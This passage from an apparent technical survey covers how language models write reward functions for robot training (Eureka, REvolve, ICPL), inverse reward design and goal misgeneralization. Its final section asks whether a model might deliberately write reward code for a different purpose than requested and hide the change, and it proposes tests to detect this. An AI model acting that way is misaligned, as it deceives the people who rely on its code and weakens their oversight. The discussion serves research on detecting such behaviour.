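| 3 | It hopped on one foot | Penalised uneven use of the legs and fast turning, but dropped both height terms |
| 4 | The penalty for a low torso was missing from the code | Restored that penalty |

The last objection came from reading the code. Someone watching a video would have noticed the missing penalty only if the duck walk had come back. A *Text2Reward* user doesn't see the code, so they could not have made this correction.

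Even a person who reads the code can miss mistakes in it. The reward term for alternating legs subtracts one entry in the robot's list of measurements from another, but judging by the order of that list, both entries are joint angles in the waist. The term for feet off the ground appears to use joint forces instead of foot contacts. The legs still alternated in the next video, and the person took this as progress. If the list is in the order it seems to be, something else caused the change, perhaps the new reward for an upright torso.

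Twenty students not involved in the research then watched two videos in random order, one of a humanoid trained with comments and one of a humanoid trained on the best reward from an ordinary Eureka search. A large majority preferred the first, which ran slightly slower but had a steadier, safer-looking gait. A search that selects for forward speed would have rejected this policy. Training with comments took only five training runs, compared with 80 for one ordinary search. But the students saw just one policy from each method, so the vote doesn't show how reliably comments lead to a better gait.

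### Starting from a person's draft

Someone who can program can also give Eureka a reward function, which the system treats as GPT-4's first attempt before continuing as usual. On every task Ma and colleagues tried, this worked better than either the human reward alone or Eureka without it, whether the human reward was good or poor.

People generally seem to know which variables matter but are less skilled at building a reward from them. Most people can see that pouring from a kettle depends on where the spout is. But it takes experience with learning algorithms to decide whether the reward should rise steadily as the spout approaches the bucket or sharply when it gets close, and how much weight to give this distance relative to a firm grip.

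The published edits fit this explanation. When GPT-4 revised the expert's reward for throwing an object between two hands, it kept the expert's four measurements (the positions and rotations of the object and the goal) and changed only the formula, and success almost doubled. The practitioners' difficulty in weighting eight ready-made features for a spacecraft landing also supports the half of the hypothesis about combining variables.

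But the experiment doesn't separate the two skills. To show how much the expert's formula contributed, Ma and colleagues would have had to give GPT-4 only the expert's variables, which they did not do. The result also doesn't mean that GPT-4 is good at choosing weights, since Eureka's search gives it many attempts.

Edits can also weaken parts of a human draft that its author cared about. The same edit made the throwing reward less sensitive to rotation, which F did not measure, so the reward would have been less suited to an expert who wanted the object to arrive in the right orientation.

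### Choosing between drivers

Because good driving is easier to recognise than to define, *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) replaces F with people's choices. In each of seven generations, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions and the system trains a policy on each. Ten people then judge 20 pairs of video clips each. For each pair, they pick the better clip or declare a tie, and tick boxes for aspects of the behaviour they liked or that need work.

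The system converts the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, in which a win against a strong opponent earns more points than a win against a weak one. GPT-4 then produces new rewards by changing one term of an existing reward or by combining terms from two. The system gives it the ticked comments on the rewards it is revising. The system divides the rewards into groups and keeps a new one if it scores at least its group's average, which can preserve a useful term in a reward that isn't the best.

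Hazra and colleagues also ran Eureka with the same human feedback, and both systems with an automatic F instead. New evaluators compared the best policies from each:

| Method | Driving | Humanoid running | Opening a door by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
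| Eureka, automatic | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback raised both systems' scores on all three tasks, by 46 to 72 points for REvolve and 79 to 123 for Eureka. Under the usual Elo formula, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, so the human driver's 11-point lead over REvolve is negligible. The search method also mattered, since REvolve without human feedback scored higher on the driving task than Eureka with it.

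Seven generations require 1,400 human comparisons, and training the drivers took about 50 hours per generation on 16 GPUs, or two weeks in total. These demands limited the researchers to two random seeds.

### Picking the best and worst of six

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used far fewer human choices. ICPL stands for in-context preference learning. The language model learns from choices included in its prompt, and its weights don't change. In each of five rounds, the model writes six reward functions, and a person watches a video of each resulting policy and picks the best and the worst. Finding the best of six takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Choosing among the five round winners takes four more, for a total of 5 × 9 + 4 = 49 comparisons.

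The language model receives the code of the best and worst rewards and the values their terms took during training. It also gets a summary of how the winning rewards have changed from round to round, but no score and no explanation of the person's choice.

Yu and colleagues first simulated the person's choices using each benchmark's own measure. On nine Isaac tasks, ICPL did about as well as a version of Eureka that also wrote six working rewards per round but, unlike ICPL, had access to the scores. Older methods take a neural network that starts with no knowledge of the task and train it to predict a person's choices. Even with 15,000 comparisons, they fell short of ICPL on all but the two easiest tasks. On the Ant task, the best of them scored 8.54 and ICPL scored 12.04.

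Much of that lead comes from GPT-4's existing knowledge, since thirty rewards written without feedback reached 9.35 on the same task. When volunteers made the choices and GPT-4o wrote the rewards, ICPL reached 11.14 on Ant. On the humanoid it scored 8.39, essentially the same as the 8.31 reached without feedback. These scores are also for the candidate that did best on the benchmark's measure, which may not be the one the volunteer preferred.

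The effect of human choices is easier to see in a task with no such measure, such as when Yu and colleagues asked for a humanoid that jumps "like a real human". The most common result was a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. It left the ground, so it would have passed a test based on height. In the first round, the volunteer instead chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but stayed on the floor. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping.

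The reward had the same four terms throughout, for upward movement, sideways movement, contact force and the leg joints. GPT-4o mostly changed their scales. The term for upward movement went from e^(rise / 0.1) to e^(rise / 0.03), so rising 5 cm in one step earned 5.3 instead of 1.6. The volunteer could recognise a better jump without knowing what scale to ask for.

A volunteer chose the best video of agents trained with 180 rewards that the language model had written without feedback. Seventeen of 20 other people preferred the ICPL jump to the one in that video, so ICPL's advantage doesn't come only from having a person pick the winner at the end, though the viewers saw only one video from each method. ICPL participants also have to wait several hours between rounds while the new policies train.

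### Training the writer on preferences

Feedback in a prompt helps with one task and has to start again with the next. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) describes a way to train the writer itself, using preferences between reward functions for ARMMAN, the Indian non-profit that calls mothers. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a language model more likely to produce the preferred answer in a pair. Let m be how much more the model has come to favour reward A over reward B since training began, on a logarithmic scale. If A is the better reward with probability q, the model is trained to minimise

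−q·log σ(βm) − (1 − q)·log σ(−βm)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β sets how far the model may move from its starting point. With q = 0.9, the loss is lowest when σ(βm) = 0.9, so the model learns a strong preference for A.

Requests about public health are often ambiguous and the data are scarce, so q is uncertain. The robust method trains against the least favourable q within a range around the estimate. If the range is 0.1 either way, an estimate of 0.9 is treated as 0.8, and the model still learns to favour A, but less strongly. An estimate of 0.6 is treated as 0.5, and the model learns no preference. Weak evidence therefore has little influence on the rewards the model writes.

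The paper reports results comparable to a method that revises rewards through repeated self-reflection, at a much lower cost per request. The gain in robustness applies to noisy preferences, not to errors that all labelers share. If everyone who labels the pairs misreads "technically challenged" in the same way, q will be close to 1 and the model will learn the misreading with high confidence. Training also fixes the trade-off between groups in the model's weights, whereas the Social Choice Language Model lets the user choose the rule that determines it.

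### Asking before writing

Asking the user a short question before training could save several rounds of video feedback. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) proposes that a language model generate several possible solutions to a request, then ask the question whose answer is expected to rule out the most solutions. The researchers tested this on a guessing game and programming problems, but the idea also applies to reward functions.

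Suppose a model drafts eight reward functions for "open the drawer". Seven reward pulling the handle and one rewards pulling the edge, while four reward opening the drawer fully and four reward leaving it ajar. Asking whether to use the handle yields only 0.54 bits of information on average, because the answer will probably be yes, which eliminates just one draft. Asking how far to open the drawer yields a full bit, because either answer eliminates half of the drafts. That second question would have revealed GPT-4's literal interpretation of "open" before anyone trained a policy.

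The method can only select questions about differences between the draft reward functions. If all eight drafts for clearing a table count a plate on the floor as cleared, the method will not select a question about plates on the floor.

### Showing as well as telling

Demonstrations can clarify a vague word, but they don't show which of their details matter. If a person guides a robot arm past a laptop three times, always slowly and always on the left, the robot can't tell whether the laptop, the speed or the side matters. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, and *Masked IRL* (2025) combines such demonstrations with language to narrow down which details matter.

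A language model turns the instruction into a mask that marks each part of the state as relevant or irrelevant. Training then penalizes changes in the learned reward when only an irrelevant part changes. If the instruction is vague, such as "stay away" with no object named, the language model uses the demonstrations to work out what the person meant. For example, if every demonstrated path curves around the laptop but not the cup, the person probably meant the laptop.

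Here the person shows how to act and the language model decides what matters, which is the part language models seem to do better. A wrong mask can still do harm by making the robot ignore something the person was trying to show. The learned reward is also a neural network, so nobody can check it line by line.

### The written reward as evidence

All these methods ask the person for more information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, instead change how the agent uses the reward it already has. Their agent treats the written reward as evidence about the objective, and assumes that the author chose a reward that works well in the environment they had in mind:

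P(written reward | true objective) ∝ e^(β × V)

V is how good the resulting behaviour would be in that environment, judged by the true objective. A higher β means a more careful author. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible objective.

Take the table-clearing robot and a reward of 1 per object removed. One hypothesis is that the person cares only about clearing. The other is that each broken glass also costs them 5. Before seeing the reward, the robot considers both equally likely. In a home with glasses, it has two options:

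| | Sweep quickly | Clear carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Objects removed | 10 | 8 |
| Glasses broken | 2 | 0 |
| Value if only clearing matters | 10 | 8 |
| Value if each broken glass costs 5 | 0 | 8 |

Suppose the author had a kitchen with only plastic dishes in mind, and could have written either this plain reward or one with a penalty of 5 per broken glass. Both rewards would lead to the same behaviour in that kitchen, so an author who cared about glasses would be just as likely to leave the penalty out as one who didn't. The plain reward is therefore no evidence either way, and the probability that the author cares about glasses stays at 50%. Sweeping has an expected value of 5 and clearing carefully has 8, so the robot should clear carefully.

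Now suppose the author had in mind a kitchen with glasses, where the plain reward makes the robot sweep and the penalty makes it careful. With β = 0.5, an author who cared about glasses would choose the plain reward with probability e^0/(e^0 + e^4), or 1.8%. One who didn't care would choose it with probability e^5/(e^5 + e^4), or 73%. The probability that the author cares falls to 0.018/(0.018 + 0.731), or 2.4%. Sweeping is now worth about 9.8, so the robot should sweep. The code is identical in both cases, but the missing penalty is evidence about what the author cares about only if the author had in mind a kitchen where the penalty would change the robot's behavior.

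In the original paper's main example, the designer of a reward for crossing terrain never considers lava, but the agent later encounters it. An agent that follows the reward literally may walk through the lava. The proposed agent treats the reward as uninformative about lava and plans cautiously, giving weight to the plausible objectives under which its plan would score worst.

### When the author is a language model

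Inverse reward design assumes that the reward's author knows the true objective and has some idea of how the agent will behave under the reward. A language model's only information about the objective is the task description, so its code is evidence of how it interpreted that description. Some of its choices aren't evidence even of that. The tiny penalty that GPT-4 copied from a chair-pushing example into its reward for a drawer task doesn't show what the person wants. If the environment summary includes no contact forces, their absence from the code doesn't mean the person is indifferent to force.

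Eureka tests each candidate reward by training an agent with it and scoring the result with the fitness function F. The winning reward is therefore good evidence of what F favors, but it is evidence of what the person wants only as far as F matches that. The 16 candidates are not independent evidence either, because one model wrote them all from the same sentence and they may share a mistake.

A person's choices in ICPL come closer to meeting the assumption. The volunteer who picked the two-legged attempt had seen the behaviour produced by each of six rewards and judged it by their own idea of a jump. An agent could apply the same reasoning to that choice if it also knew what the videos showed and left out.

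### What the videos leave out

People can correct only the faults they see. In their tests with volunteers, Yu and colleagues had to drop a task in which a four-legged robot follows random speed commands, because nobody could tell from a video whether it was doing so. Too much force is just as hard to see, as with the care robot that pressed on a patient's arm.

People can miss rare faults even when the faults are easy to recognise. If a policy knocks over a glass in one in 50 rollouts, a person who watches 20 rollouts has a 67% chance of never seeing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they would need to watch 149. Selecting rollouts for unusual states or low rewards might help, but a faulty reward may be high in the cases the person needs to see.

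Conditions can also change after the feedback ends. Hazra and colleagues used REvolve's best driving reward to train new policies in a simulated area with heavier traffic. These policies lasted an average of 135 out of 1,000 steps, compared with 99 for policies trained with Eureka's reward and all 1,000 for a human driver. The researchers suspect that the policy's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, so the reward may not be the cause. Even so, the evaluators' approval of the driving in lighter traffic was little indication of how the policies would perform in heavier traffic.

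A correction can also undo an earlier one, as when GPT-4 dropped the penalty for a low torso while fixing the hop. Saved rollouts can help prevent this with little extra work. If the system had kept rollouts of the duck walk and an upright run, it could have checked that each new reward still ranked the upright run higher, and the person would not have had to object to the duck walk twice. CARD similarly checks its revisions against known successes and failures.

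## Whose goal the trained policy pursues

After several rounds of correction, a person may accept a policy without knowing whose goal it pursues. Whose goal it is depends partly on what "pursue" means. A policy can act as if it had a goal, behave as it does because of an objective used in training, or contain a representation of a goal. Any of these can be true without the others.

### Three meanings of "pursue"

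*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) connects the behavioural meaning with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". On this view, no observer-independent fact settles whether a system has goals. An observer can only ask how well beliefs and desires describe what the system does. In a similar spirit, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a policy's behaviour as consistent with a goal in a given setting if the policy does well at that goal there without further tuning, whether or not it represents the goal. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals. If every object on a table is a plate, a robot's clearing the table is consistent with both "clear the plates" and "clear everything".

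Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of judgement into a calculation on a small grid. They calculated the probability that a recorded path came from an agent heading for a particular square, rather than from a "device" following a fixed rule for reacting to the type of square in front of it. The probability of an agent was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The researchers generated these paths with simple rules instead of taking them from trained policies, and they note that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

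The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. Any policy perfectly maximises a reward for doing exactly what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure that can exclude the system's own actions from the candidate goals, which avoids this trivial answer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

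The training objective is easier to establish because it is recorded. It consists of the reward function that the learning algorithm used, plus F if a search used F to choose between rewards. It stays the same even if the policy ends up doing something else.

For the third meaning, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the term "internally-represented goals". In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found such a goal in a 3.5-million-parameter network that steers a mouse through mazes towards cheese. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of numbers) tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers could often send the mouse to a place of their choice by changing one of the 32,768 numbers at that point.

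However, the network had more than one goal. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and in some mazes the mouse still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice between the cheese and the corner with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

The Shadow Hand's controller plausibly has a goal in the behavioural sense. "Reach the next target" describes its movements better than "maximise the reward code", because the hand never learned to collect reward by hovering just short of a target. The controller also has a known training objective, but whether it has an internal goal is much less certain. It must receive the target rotation as input, because the target changes during a run, but it may need only to convert the difference between the current and target rotations into joint movements.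 The maze network, by contrast, had to find the cheese in an image. The Eureka paper doesn't examine the inside of the hand's network, so its results can't show whether the controller has an internal goal.

### The case for the person

One answer is that the trained policy pursues the goal of the person who sets the task and can reject the result. On this view, the language model that writes the reward function is a tool for reaching that person's goal, much as a compiler is a tool for running a programmer's code.

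Eureka provides the best evidence. Its search kept the revised throwing reward because of its score on F, the person's test, regardless of what GPT-4 had said about the edit. Some rewards very unlike the expert's also scored well. If very different reward functions all produce policies that pass the test, the test explains the policies' success better than any one reward function does.

This argument is weaker when the person supplies less of the test. The Gran Turismo search by Ma and colleagues had no F, and LEARN-Opt, the system by Cardenoso and Caarls, writes its own, so the person only describes the task at the start and accepts or rejects the policy at the end. Rejecting a bad policy doesn't produce a good one, and if all the candidates share a misreading of the description, the person has nothing better to choose.

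### The case for the writer

A task description can leave things out, but reward code must assign a number to every situation. GPT-4 supplied most of the cube-lifting reward, for example, so its code determined which behaviours training favoured where the person had said nothing. When the model that writes the reward also judges the results, as with the request about "technically challenged" mothers, its interpretation of the request guides the whole search.

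A language model's interpretation of a request affects the policy only through the reward code, which may not match that interpretation. For example, a policy that exploited the faulty speed penalty in the Shadow Hand's reward would be pursuing neither what the person wanted nor what GPT-4 described as the person's goal. Engineers made other choices in the code, such as the weights that GPT-4 copied from a worked example.

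### The case for neither

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it is a mistake to treat reward as the trained agent's goal. Reward changes the agent during training, and the agent may come to value something else entirely. In a policy-gradient method such as PPO, the algorithm that trained the MiniGrid policies, each update has roughly this form:

change in the network's weights ∝ A · ∇ log π(action | state)

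The gradient ∇ log π is the change to the weights that makes the chosen action more likely in that state. The advantage A measures how much better things went than expected. The reward affects the size and direction of the update only through A. Deleting the reward code after training would not change the policy's behavior.

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later understand what the button does, but pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish, so a robot that had come to care about clearing rubbish would have a reason to leave the button alone.

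One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, training also selects for reaching red objects.

Turner acknowledges some of the argument's limits, and a note added in 2023 restricts it to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the environment. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern disagrees and considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms. The objection is strongest for planners. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) points out that Eureka's final product is a trained network, whereas *Language to Rewards* gives the reward function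 to a controller that plans with it. That controller uses the reward code to choose each action, so the reward is its target.

A small trained controller has no input that tells it about reward, so the idea of seeking reward for its own sake hardly applies to it. The policy could still have the person's goal or the writer's. If reward and success always go together in training, it may well learn to seek success. Turner's argument shows only that the reward code doesn't guarantee this.

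### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization shows that a policy can learn something other than the objective in its reward. It happens when a policy stays competent in a new situation but works towards a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization with CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10 and everything else gave 0, so the reward matched what the researchers wanted. They trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach.

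The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, "move right" had earned the same reward as "get the coin". When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often.

Even a single agent may not have one learned goal. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward, and in this agent the two had learned different things. The critic gave high estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers let the agent walk through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

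Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more often than a policy that kept moving and jumping to the right, which got it in 55.50%.

Their own method, ACE, let an agent explore 50 of the new levels without any reward. It then formed two hypotheses about what the original reward was for, reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end. The reward had left this open, and a person could settle it by looking at two pictures and choosing one. After this choice and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for a version that pursued both hypotheses without asking. The result is hard to check because ACE is proprietary, and its agent had practised on the new kind of level while the standard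 agent had not.

Changing the training levels also helps. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes training that concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. The researchers also checked that the failed policies were pursuing a substitute goal. In two cheese-finding tasks, these policies did well on levels where the intended and substitute goals coincided. Where the goals differed, they scored well on the substitute, although training had never used it as a reward.

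Shah and colleagues describe an agent that could see its own past rewards. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than a random policy, even though it observed repeated penalties. This fits Turner's view well, since an agent that sought reward would have had good reason to stop following the partner.

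### Which goal a policy learns

The reward alone doesn't determine which substitute a policy will learn. In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more in a different maze.

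Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession. They then gave each agent a choice between every possible pair of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training. The choices were mostly consistent. In 89.73% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

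Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. If a system changes the reward while the policy is still learning, as Zeng and colleagues' system did by adjusting the reward's weights, the final policy could therefore keep a preference from an earlier version of the reward. Nobody could find that preference by reading the final version. Eureka's search avoids this problem because it trains a new policy for each candidate reward.

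Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. People, rather than a language model, wrote the CoinRun reward. But language models often add intermediate rewards, which could make the problem worse. Langosco and colleagues expect policies to favour substitute goals that are simpler or give a more frequent signal. In another of their games, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, but it learned to collect keys and kept collecting them after it had more than it could use. A reward writer might well add a bonus for each key, which would give the agent a second reason to hoard them.

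If a policy hoards keys, the written reward can help to show why. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy with a misspecified reward scores well on that reward, while a policy that has learned the wrong goal scores badly on it:

| Behaviour | Score on the written reward | Score on the intended objective | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks in circles collecting a bonus for each step | High | Low | The reward |
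| Avoids every obstacle and runs past the coin | Low | Low | The learned goal |
| Gets stuck or moves at random | Low | Low | The policy's competence |
| Turns the object to each target without hovering nearby | Moderate | High | The reward, without visible harm |

Both scores are low in the second and third rows, so someone has to watch the policy to tell the two cases apart. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a reward can be wrong and the policy can also misgeneralize from it. In that case, correcting the reward code may not be enough.

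### Changing one thing at a time

An experiment could separate the person's influence from that of the language model that writes the reward. Suppose the task description is "open the drawer" and F measures only how far the drawer opens. Researchers would have several language models write rewards from that description, train policies on those rewards, and measure something that neither the description nor F covers, such as the force on the handle.

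They would then keep the writer and the words the same but change what the person meant. For example, the owner of an antique desk and the owner of a jammed toolbox might type the same sentence. The writer would receive identical text, so its code could not depend on which owner had asked. Any systematic difference between the policies would have to come from F or from the owners' feedback.

| What changes | If the policies differ | If the policies stay the same |
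|---|---|---|
| The writer | The writer's choices affect the behaviour | The words, F and training settle the behaviour, or the writers share an assumption |
| The person's unspoken wish | F or feedback conveys the wish | The wish doesn't reach the policy |
| The training conditions | The learned goal depends on more than the reward | The goal is stable across these conditions |

To test whether the choice of language model affects the trained policy, each model would need to write many reward functions. The choice matters if policies trained on one model's rewards pull with 10 to 20 newtons and those trained on another's pull with 50 to 60. If both sets range from 10 to 60, chance explains the differences between policies as well as the choice of model does.

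Wang and colleagues' comparison of three writers comes close to the first row, because all three received the same prompt for the same MiniGrid tasks. On KeyCorridor, agents trained on Opus 5's first rewards succeeded 84.2% of the time, compared with 52.1% for Haiku 4.5. The gap is about twice its standard error, so it may be real. However, results from Haiku alone had a standard deviation of 44 points, and on DoorKey-8×8, which of a model's own rewards was used seemed to explain most of the variation. Success rate also shows only whether an agent finished the task, not how, so it measures the writers' skill better than their interpretations.

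For the second row, the closest result is from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. When Gemini 3 received no description of the objective, its prompt for the insulin task was the same whether the hidden objective was health or money. These objectives can differ sharply. For a blood sugar reading of 300 milligrams per decilitre and no insulin, the health objective gives a penalty of about 30 and the money objective gives none.

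Gemini 3's rewards matched neither objective well, and the difference between the two agreement scores could be due to chance. Agreement with the money objective rose sharply once a description explained it, so Gemini 3 could follow this wish when it was stated. The experiment didn't include trained policies, so it can't show whether F or feedback would have conveyed the unstated wish.

In CoinRun, an example of the third row, changing 2% of the training levels was enough to change what the agent pursued, even though the reward stayed the same. Whoever chooses the training levels therefore also influences the agent's goal, probably without realizing it.

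### Human engineers also interpret

People have always relied on engineers to turn their wishes into rewards, and engineers often get the rewards wrong, as the food-and-water experiment showed. So having a language model interpret those wishes doesn't in itself create a new kind of risk.

When many people use the same language model, one misreading can affect all of their projects. Suppose 100 people make the same ambiguous request, and any interpreter has a 10% chance of misreading it. If 100 engineers work independently, about 10 projects go wrong, usually between 4 and 16. If everyone uses the same language model and it always reads those words the same way, the average is still 10, but there is a 10% chance that all 100 go wrong and a 90% chance that none do.

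Real cases lie in between. A language model's responses vary, and engineers share habits too, since most participants in the food-and-water experiment made the same mistake. Shared errors are also easier to correct for everyone at once, for instance by improving the documentation the model receives.

An engineer can also learn things that nobody puts into words, for example by visiting the workshop, seeing that the desk is an antique, and asking about it. A language model has read about far more tasks than any engineer has worked on and can often guess what people usually want, but it doesn't know this particular person. The simulated stakeholder in EARS can bring up common concerns about lockdowns, but it can't reveal what a particular health minister would refuse to do.

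The third difference is accountability. An engineer who chose a weight can explain the choice, remember the conversation behind it, and face consequences if it causes harm. GPT-4 can produce an explanation, but the explanation may not match the code. The model faces no consequences, so responsibility falls on the people who chose it, designed F, or accepted the policy. Perhaps none of them has read the reward function. They might not read an engineer's code either, but the engineer would have known what it was supposed to do.

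### Misreading or deliberate departure

A language model may write the wrong reward function because it misunderstood the request, or because it understood the request and deliberately wrote code for a different purpose. The resulting policies could look identical, but the remedies differ. A clearer description should correct a misunderstanding, but a model that deliberately departs from the request could ignore the clarification or hide the change better.

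Most known faults in rewards written by language models look like misreadings or ordinary coding errors. The interface mistakes in MiniGrid disappeared when the documentation improved, and GPT-4 ranked the drawer rollouts better after the description included the words "as much as possible". Where GPT-4's explanations contradicted its code, the errors were easy to see and showed no common purpose. GPT-4 also added a penalty to save energy when the task was only to run fast, but its output disclosed the penalty.

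None of this is evidence of deliberate departure, or strong evidence against it. Wang and colleagues sorted faulty rewards by what was wrong with the code and did not investigate why the model wrote them that way. Results from other kinds of coding can't settle the question, because training and selection come between reward code and a robot's behaviour. A search with a good F would discard a reward that obviously damaged performance.

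Researchers could test this directly by having the model state its interpretation of each request before writing the code, then comparing the two over many tasks. Some tasks should give the model a plausible reason to prefer a different outcome than the one requested. Honest mistakes would mostly differ in direction, but shared habits could also produce patterns, so the researchers would need matched tasks without such a reason. They would also need to check quantities that F ignores, such as the force on the drawer handle, because the search would not filter out departures there.
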